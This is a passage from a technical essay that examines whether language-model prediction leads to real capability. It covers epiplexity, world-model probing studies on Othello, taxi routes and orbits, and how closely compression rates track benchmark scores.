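If language models closely approximated Solomonoff induction, supporters could argue that training finds any pattern with a short enough description, without having to examine each network. They can't make that argument at present, and Sutskever no longer describes the models as near-ideal learners. In November 2025 he told Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". The attainment step therefore depends on what researchers find when they look inside trained networks and test them on unfamiliar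 data.

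## What a predictor with limited computing power can learn from data

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited time to work everything out from scratch, so it can be a misleading guide to real learners, as chess shows. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect play by searching every possible game to its end. Kolmogorov complexity therefore implies that there's almost nothing to know about chess beyond its rules. But the search would take impossibly long. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and ended up with a network of tens of millions of parameters that played at a superhuman level. Similarly, the blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* points out that a short program could list every theorem accepted by the proof checker Lean by trying all possible strings.

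Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that we can't measure what AlphaZero learned without accounting for limits on computation. They propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which is how much structure a learner can extract from data with a given amount of computation.

### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues start from three claims that have mathematical support but seem to conflict with practice.

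In standard information theory, computation can't create information. If f is a fixed function, the entropy of f(X) is never greater than that of X, and a similar rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity. Text generated by a language model should therefore add no information to what is already in the model and its training data. Yet developers improve models by training them on this synthetic text.

Another is that the order of the data doesn't matter. In Shannon's theory,

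H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

so X followed by Y contains as much information as Y followed by X. But language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left. Similarly, Yudkowsky's list of a product and its prime factors would be far easier to predict if the factors came first.

Finzi and colleagues also dispute the remaining claim, that a model trained to predict data can only copy the distribution the data came from. No model has a lower expected loss than the true source, so learning anything the source didn't use seems unnecessary. This is close to Patel's objection that a system trained on human writing might never surpass people. In reply, they use Sutskever's example of a mystery novel, where the author may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, but a predictor has to reason from the clues to the murderer.

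### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Take all the programs that can calculate the probability of a dataset X, and generate similar data, within a time limit t. Let Q be the program P that minimizes the length of a two-part code:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that remain:

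Sₜ(X) = |Q|

Hₜ(X) = E[log₂ 1/Q(X)]

The table gives an invented example with a million bits of data.

| Program | Running time | Program length | Bits to encode the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess uniformly | 1 second | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Use a few patterns | 1 minute | 10,000 | 800,000 | 810,000 |
| Use many patterns | 1 hour | 100,000 | 600,000 | 700,000 |
| Simulate the source | 1,000 years | 5,000 | 200,000 | 205,000 |

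With a limit of one minute, the data has an epiplexity of 10,000 bits. With a limit of one day, the epiplexity rises to 100,000 bits, and the time-bounded entropy falls to 600,000 bits. With unlimited time, the epiplexity is only 5,000 bits, because the simulation makes the list of patterns unnecessary.

The pseudorandom source in Mazor and colleagues' counterexample shows that computation can create randomness without structure. The generator's 2,000-bit output has a Shannon entropy of at most 1,000 bits, the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy of such an output is close to its full length for an observer limited to polynomial time. Its epiplexity stays nearly constant however long the output is, because the observer can do no better than guess.

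In Conway's Game of Life, computation creates structure too. The game takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce "gliders" that travel across the grid and "guns" that fire streams of gliders. An observer with enough computing power can predict a distant future state by applying the rules repeatedly. One with less can learn to recognize the objects and learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Describing the objects and their behaviour takes more bits than stating the rules, so the observer with less computing power has more to learn.

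Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence. Their general existence theorem shows only that, if one-way functions exist, some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length. This minimum is far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data, so the claim that human text contains a great deal of learnable structure depends on measurements.

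### Measuring what a network has learned

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. In the earlier example of a network trained on a billion tokens, this area was a billion bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the loss falls steadily over a long period of training.

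This estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, so it isn't itself a bound. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A badly tuned network that learns slowly also has a larger area than a faster learner with the same final loss, even though it hasn't learned more. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by tuning the training settings and searching for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total code for each computing budget.

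A stricter method, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe in full, uses a teacher and a student. Alice trains a teacher network on real data and wants to send Bob a student network that predicts about as well. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained students and the same random seed, so their students generate the same numbered list of candidate texts. Alice chooses a candidate in such a way that her choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends Bob its number. Both train their students on that text and repeat the process. The total number of bits is approximately

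Σ KL(teacher‖student)

summed over the training steps. Alice pays only for the differences between teacher and student. She doesn't pay for the unpredictable details of the real text, because Bob never needs that particular text.

The result is a valid description of the student. In tests with 100-million-parameter networks, it used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as a prequential code. Researchers can measure its length by adding up the divergences, without sending anything. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. The stricter method still has limits because it measures the student rather than the teacher and counts things the student learned early and later forgot.

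### Learning more than the source used

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify any rule. The researchers trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps.

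Rule 15 produces a regular pattern. The networks learned it quickly, and it had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. Rule 30 produces chaotic output, and the loss didn't fall. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide. The loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally long, so the length of the generating program doesn't indicate how much there is to learn from its output.

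In another experiment, some networks predicted the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. At low computing budgets, the direct networks gave shorter total codes, and their epiplexity grew with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave shorter codes and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule. The equivalent for human text might be to simulate the physics of the world that contains the writers. That is far from feasible, so Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data.

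The experiment closest to the mystery novel used sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. A random table gave the probability of each next symbol given the current one. The program that generated the sequence only had to look up probabilities and sample from them. The network saw the table with some probabilities missing, so it had to estimate those from the sequence so far. It learned both to use the probabilities it was shown and to estimate the missing ones, and its loss reached the level expected from combining the two. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network saw all or none of it.

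This supports the modelling step, because better prediction required the network to learn a method of inference that the source never used.

Such inference can require a lot of computation. In a harder version of the experiment, the researchers hid up to five bits of a 32-cell row and asked the networks for the result of four steps of rule 30. The networks reached the best possible loss, and epiplexity rose with the number of hidden bits, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with that number. A real network may therefore never learn to infer causes that are hard to recover, even if doing so would lower its loss. Both experiments also trained networks on a single task, whereas the tokens in web text that need a particular kind of reasoning may be rare.

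### A chess format that is harder to predict

The clearest case of a model performing better despite a worse loss comes from chess games on the site Lichess. Finzi and colleagues wrote each game in two orders, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would have the same total loss on either. A limited predictor can work out the board from the moves by tracking the pieces, but predicting the moves from the board is harder because it requires inferring how the game might have reached that position.

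The models had 1 million to 160 million parameters and were trained on about 5 billion tokens. The board-first order gave a higher loss but a higher epiplexity. At small computing budgets the two orders showed no difference, probably because the models had learned only surface statistics common to both.

The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter versions of both models on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On chess puzzles rated above 2,000, the models were about equally accurate. On judging which side was ahead and by how much, with nine possible answers, the board-first model was significantly more accurate despite its higher loss in pretraining.

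Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a better representation of the board, which is plausible, but some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the format. The evaluation task presented a board followed by an answer, much like the board-first training data. The other model's training data always put the board at the end of a game, so that model was never trained to predict moves from it. The puzzles presented moves first, which should have favoured the other model, but it did no better on them. This is some evidence that format isn't the whole explanation.

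### Why text may teach more than images

Pretraining on text improves performance on tasks as different as controlling robots and proving theorems, while pretraining on images hasn't had such broad effects. To find out why, Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using the teacher–student method and networks of up to 160 million parameters. Each character or pixel counted as one token. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the least even though they contained the most information in total, because over 99 percent of that information was random detail such as exact pixel values.

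They also extrapolated to a trillion tokens using published scaling laws. If computing power isn't the constraint, their formula is

S = (β / (1 − β)) D₀^β D^(1−β)

where D is the number of tokens, and β and D₀ describe how the loss falls with more data. With the constants they list, this gives about 90 billion bits for text and about 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. These are about 3 percent and less than 0.2 percent of the total information. (The formula gives natural units, which are converted to bits here.)

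The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because a text token in this calculation is a word or part of a word, while an image token is a single pixel. Encoding images with a learned vocabulary of visual codes raised their epiplexity considerably, so the result depends on how the data is represented as well as what it contains. Text still ranked first, though, when each character was a token.

This is compatible with Levine's view that language models copy concepts people have already formed. People leave out most of the random detail when they describe something, which may be part of why text has more learnable structure per token.

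### What a final loss leaves out

A model's final loss measures how much of the data it can't predict, whereas epiplexity measures how much it had to learn to reach that loss. A network trained on 0101 repeated has almost no loss, and one trained on coin flips has a high loss, but neither has learned much. Two models can also reach the same loss on different data after learning very different amounts.

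This weakens any inference from low loss to ability when the models learned from different data, or from the same data in different formats. It weakens the falling-loss claim less, because that claim compares losses on the same text, where a model that predicts better has usually found more structure. Even on the same data, models with equal loss can have different description lengths. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reached a given loss with shorter teacher–student codes than smaller ones, so a longer code doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

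Finzi and colleagues emphasize that epiplexity is "not a guarantee" of out-of-distribution generalization. It measures how much structure there is, regardless of what the structure is about. A model could learn a great deal from chess games without getting any better at translating French.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity, independent of how the learning is done. Epiplexity is defined in terms of the best program within a time limit. The attainment step also requires training to find a program close to that one, which the definition does not guarantee.

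### Follow-up tests

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) called the link between epiplexity and out-of-distribution generalization "largely untested". The team, which includes two of the original researchers, trained separate 124-million-parameter models on five kinds of text, including scientific papers, computer code and web pages. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average scores on seven tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). This is suggestive at best, because there are only five data points and the kinds of text differ in many other ways.

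Su and colleagues also used epiplexity to choose training data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither standard estimate provides a signal that takes little compute and can train a network directly, so they forecast the gain in epiplexity from each data source by fitting curves to its loss. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3 percent on ten tasks, compared with 42.8 percent for an existing selection method and 42.2 percent for sampling in proportion to the size of each source. The gain is small but larger than the variation between runs.

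Their experiment with synthetic text is less convincing. They rewarded a GPT-2 model for generating text that raised the estimated epiplexity of another GPT-2 model's training data. The second model became worse at predicting real web text, but its average score on a set of language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7 after fine-tuning, another case of worse prediction with better downstream performance. However, text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on the reward for high epiplexity.

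*PRECOCIAL* (2026) compared programs that generate synthetic pretraining data. It trained networks on each program's output and then on Wikipedia text. Networks whose synthetic data had higher epiplexity tended to predict the Wikipedia text better (a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of loss), while the final loss on the synthetic data was almost uncorrelated with Wikipedia perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches for better programs, an intermediate version had higher epiplexity than the final one but led to worse prediction.

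## Whether trained predictors model what produced their data

Epiplexity measures how much a network has learned, but not what. To find out whether a network models the source of its data, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input.

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's activations to predict some fact about the situation, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information. But a powerful probe might work out the fact itself. This is less likely with a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations. The network might also contain the information without using it. To check, researchers edit the activations so that the probe predicts a different fact, then see whether the network's output changes to match.

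### A board learned from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried both methods on Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token naming a square, and the data included no board, colours or rules.

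The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because another version, trained without the quarter of the game tree that begins with one particular opening move, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on unseen games.

A probe with one hidden layer identified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to flip one disc in each of 1,000 positions. After the edits, the model's predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 before. The edits worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach.

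Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent, so the more powerful probe may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model's activations, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by finding that the model represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6 percent accurate, against 75 percent for one that looked for colours. Adding a vector to the activations flipped a disc in the model's representation, and the predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors.

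Later work supports the finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models with up to 99 percent accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes of Othello-GPT with guesses based on move summaries that ignore flipping, and concluded that the case for a world model is strongest when the probes classify discs as "mine" or "yours".

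A network can represent the board accurately without having learned the general rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found Othello-GPT updating its board with a large collection of local rules. One rule applies only when A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent. A person would learn a single flipping rule that applies to every line on the board. Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough to identify legal moves.

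### Beliefs about a hidden process

The moves in Othello determine the board exactly, so a model tracking the board doesn't face the uncertainty of a mystery reader weighing several suspects. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent this kind of uncertainty. They quote Sutskever's remark that good prediction requires understanding the reality behind each token, and offer a mathematical version of it.

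Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. After each digit x, the observer updates the probability η of each stage j:

η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here P(x, j | i) is the probability that a source at stage i emits x and moves to stage j, and P(x) is the probability the observer gave to x. The resulting list of probabilities is called a belief state. After "01", the observer is sure that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The chance of a 0 is 1/2 in both cases, but the probabilities for later digits differ. A predictor that kept only its next-digit probabilities would therefore predict those later digits less well.

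Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources of this kind. For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations at the last layer reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map put every point near the centre, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

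Another source emitted two random bits, then a third bit showing whether they differed. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95), but not distances between the next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore learned distinctions that affect only later predictions.

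This is strong evidence for the attainment step on very simple sources, with at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues didn't test how the networks update their beliefs. They also note that the belief states for natural language would have more dimensions than a network has room for, so the network would have to compress them. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to real text by hiding an eight-state variable in realistic documents. A linear map from the trained model's activations recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's probabilities.

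### The taxi model's map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can predict next tokens accurately and still have a very poor world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a program that chooses columns at random picks a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

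Their tests therefore examine longer continuations. If two routes through a city end at the same intersection, a model with the right map should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different intersections, it should allow some continuations after only one. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using three kinds of route. They generated the "noisy" shortest routes by randomly changing street lengths. For the last column, they replaced 10 percent of the model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

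| Training routes | Number | Legal next turns | Same-place score | Different-place score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Noisy shortest | 31 million | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 91 million | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. Even the random-walk model scored only 0.50 on the same-place test, and only about half of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced 75 percent of the turns. Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from its routes, which included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a much better map, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the result.

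In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 percent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also inserted the pattern for an intersection and fed the model a turn. The correct next intersection's pattern then grew most for 77 percent of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93 percent. Moving the taxi's encoded position next to its destination could make the model take the final turn, so the model was using the map.

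The model makes mistakes because it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long, unfamiliar rides the pattern for the current position weakens until others interfere with it. Training rides started 9 moves from their destination, whereas the rides used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves away. Strengthening the correct pattern or removing the interference substantially reduced the illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the same-place test. The activations indicated the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

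This convincingly answers the claim that the random-walk model lacks a map. The failures still matter, but mainly for the usability step, because the model has the map but can't always use it out of distribution. The answer is less convincing for the models trained on shortest routes, which almost always failed after a few detours.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) shows that models trained on the same routes can learn different maps. Every model predicted legal turns 100 percent of the time, but one that also learned to predict its own next internal state had a more consistent map.

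### Orbits without Newton's law

A year after the taxi study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model learns from a few examples of a new task. If the model has a correct world model, it should quickly learn to predict any quantity that depends on the state of that world.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit these predictions found a different law in each of five samples, including one in which the force was proportional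 to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

That comparison favours the simple method, since the transformer had to infer the masses from the planets' motion. A more basic problem is that predicting orbits doesn't require calculating forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model could predict the next position by fitting an ellipse to earlier positions. If this method and Newton's predict the same positions, the loss can't distinguish them, just as it can't distinguish coin flips from card draws.

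*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the network's design affects which method it learns. The 2025 model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, with nothing to indicate which bins were neighbours. It learned only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave their network coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it could tolerate small errors. The network fitted ellipses when it had a long history of positions, but developed representations of Newtonian forces when they restricted it to the immediate past.

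Vafa and colleagues also took Othello models that could already predict moves and trained them to output the board. When a model got the board wrong, its board often still had the same legal moves as the true one. When learning new tasks, the models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. These results are compatible with the accurate probes, because a network can represent the whole board and still rely mostly on the parts that affect the next move. Training on moves also helped with other tasks. After further training, a transformer first trained on moves identified which player had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch.

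A small test on general-purpose language models is less informative. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of them, without saying that the 10 numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now much less capable than the best available.

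### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues argue that two networks can produce identical outputs while one is much worse organized inside. Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each picture came from a small network that turned a pixel's coordinates into its colour, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary training to teach another network with the same architecture to draw that skull, and the two images look the same.

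In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and both halves of the skull depend on the same components. Changing a single parameter can open the mouth or make an eye wink. The trained network has no clear symmetry until its final layer, and changing its parameters distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means concepts that should be independent interfere with one another.

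If language models have this problem, they could do well on familiar tasks but be bad at learning or inventing new things. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but got the same sum wrong when it involved chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it learned a single method of adding or enough separate ones to handle both cases.

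The skull shows that good outputs don't guarantee good organization, but it's weak evidence about how language models are organized. The trained network had only one picture to learn and enough parameters to learn each half separately, so training put little pressure on it to share components. A language model has to fit far more data into its parameters, which makes reuse more valuable. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation, but nobody knows when this happens.

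### When prediction leads to the true rules

The variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal. The taxi model trained on random walks handled detours far better than the models trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that Othello-GPT did well on their tests after training on random games, but a version trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as they forced unusual moves. Shortcuts that work in sensible play or on direct routes often fail in random games or on random routes, so a network trained on random data is more likely to learn the actual rules.

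The amount of training data could also explain these results, since there were 20 million random games and only about 140,000 championship games. But training on noisy shortest routes gave no better a map than training on plain ones, even though there were more than ten times as many noisy routes. This suggests that more data of much the same kind isn't enough.

The true rules also have to improve predictions more than a simpler method would. Tracking the board improves predictions more for most of an Othello game, but near the end simpler cues may work as well. Newton's law doesn't help a network that can already fit ellipses. Even when the true rules would lower the loss, whether training can find them depends on details such as how the data represents space and how much of the past the network receives as input.

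Most of the networks in the Othello, taxi and orbit experiments were small and learned a single subject, so the results are weak evidence about how much of a frontier model's knowledge consists of rules. Human writing is like championship games in that people usually write with a purpose, but it also covers common subjects from a huge number of angles. A language model is therefore more likely to learn the real rules of arithmetic than those of a subject that appears in a few similar documents. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to do the most harm at the edges of human knowledge, where there is little text to learn from and where Sutskever's imaginary genius would have to work.

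## How closely compression rates track benchmark scores

The falling-loss claim is that lower loss brings more capability. If this is true, the language models that predict text best should also score best on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

### What scaling laws predict

The loss of a language model is itself fairly predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that it follows power laws as models grow and train for longer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gave the formula that most researchers now use:

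L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers estimate the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text.

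Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and estimated that E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. With these values, a model with 60 million parameters and 1.2 billion training tokens should reach a loss of about 4.5, measured with natural logarithms. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about 100 times as much computation and lower the loss to 2.7. Another hundredfold increase in computation would lower it only to 1.95, if the formula still holds for a model ten times as large as the largest they trained.

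The fit gives only a rough estimate of how far the loss can fall, with a 95 percent confidence interval for E of 1.0 to 1.6. The formula also assumes that every training token is new, but developers increasingly have more computing power than new text. Qin and colleagues studied models trained on repeated or paraphrased text. They count D′ such tokens as ηD′ new ones, where η is between 0 and 1. As D′ grows, η shrinks, so the loss of a model trained on a fixed collection of text levels off however long training continues.

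The formula predicts a model's average loss but has no term for what the model can do, which is its main omission for the sufficiency argument. Predicting benchmark scores also requires knowing how loss relates to performance.

### Thirty-one models near a straight line

Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how closely compression tracks benchmark scores in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, the starting point for much of the later work. They measured the bits per character of 31 public models, with between 1.3 billion and 72 billion parameters, on web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They then compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They used only base models because post-training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text.

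In each area, average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was about −0.94 for knowledge and common sense, −0.94 for coding and −0.95 for mathematics, where −1 would mean a perfect straight line. Across all three areas combined it was −0.93, and a typical model's average score was about 3 percentage points off the line, a difference that rewording the prompts can produce. Jamba, which isn't a pure transformer, fell near the same line.

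The correlations were weaker, however, when the text did not match the subject of the benchmark. Compression of web pages had a correlation of only −0.62 with mathematics scores, and compression of code −0.83 with knowledge scores. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better (−0.93) than compression of code alone (−0.73) or mathematics papers alone (−0.79). Low loss on one kind of text is therefore evidence of ability on related tasks, which is narrower than the general capability in the sufficiency argument.

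### Contaminated data and hidden causes

Compression results and benchmark scores both overstate a model's ability if it was trained on the text or questions used to test it. To reduce the chance that models had trained on the text, Huang and colleagues used the newest text they could get, mostly from the second half of 2023. To look for leaked benchmark questions, they examined the 20 percent of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar question usually contains some words that the model rates as unlikely, so if even the lowest probabilities are fairly high, the model was probably trained on that question.

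Three of Alibaba's Qwen models showed this pattern on two mathematics benchmarks and scored above the line, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line for coding. The researchers suspected that these models had trained on material resembling the benchmarks, but they could not check this reliably.

Even with clean data, a correlation across models doesn't show that better compression causes better scores. A company with more computing power and more careful engineers will probably improve both. The 31 models also include several from the same families, so they provide fewer than 31 independent comparisons. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with compression. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores by over 10 points on multiple-choice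 benchmarks such as MMLU, which contains exam questions from 57 subjects. Scores on TriviaQA, a quiz without answer options, didn't change. The paper calls the linear relation a "universal principle", which goes well beyond this evidence.

### A curve for computer code

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear relationship between compression and scores when they tested newer coding models on the same three Python benchmarks. Formatting was part of the problem, because base models often produced placeholders or text from which a program couldn't extract any code, and so failed tasks they might have been able to do.

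The researchers therefore briefly trained each model further on 4,995 examples in the required format, stopping once almost all of its answers contained usable code. They chose examples like those the models had already seen in pretraining, to avoid teaching them anything new. They then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. To measure compression, they collected code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended.

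With these changes, the logarithm of the average score was close to linear in bits per character, with a correlation of −0.956, so each equal saving in bits multiplied the score by about the same factor. If saving 0.05 bits per character raised a score from 20 to 30 percent, the next 0.05 would raise it to 45 percent and the next to 67.5. Another would take it above 100 percent, so the relation must eventually break down.

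Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was the tail of this curve. This could be right, since any short enough stretch of a smooth curve looks straight, but the coding models in the earlier study ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 bits per character, which isn't obviously a short stretch. The newer study reports a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a linear one. If the first error is in the logarithm of the score and the second in the score itself, the two can't be compared directly. In both studies, models that compress code better also tend to program better, but the studies differ on how much scores rise with a given improvement in compression.

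### Equal loss on the same training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, came closer to establishing cause and effect by changing one feature of training at a time. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different points in training). For each, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

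Changing the training data moved the whole curve relating the two losses, but models trained on the same data followed nearly the same curve regardless of model size, learning rate or how much text the model could process at once. Changing how the model split text into tokens usually made little difference. Replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, also made little difference.

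The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu and C4 are collections of web pages, and the pages in FineWeb-Edu were selected for educational value. The Pile mixes many kinds of text, and the researchers used a version without copyrighted material.

| Training data | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
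|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile predicted general text best but were much worse at predicting the correct answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The two designs performed similarly when trained on the same collection. This supports the falling-loss claim in a restricted form: with the same training data, a given drop in loss brings roughly the same benchmark gain whether it comes from a larger model or a different design. A lower loss can go with worse performance when the training data changes.

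The 31 models in the 2024 study were trained on different data, but their benchmark scores still fell near a line when plotted against their compression rates. This is probably because their developers used broadly similar mixtures of web pages, books and code, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose datasets that differ more sharply.

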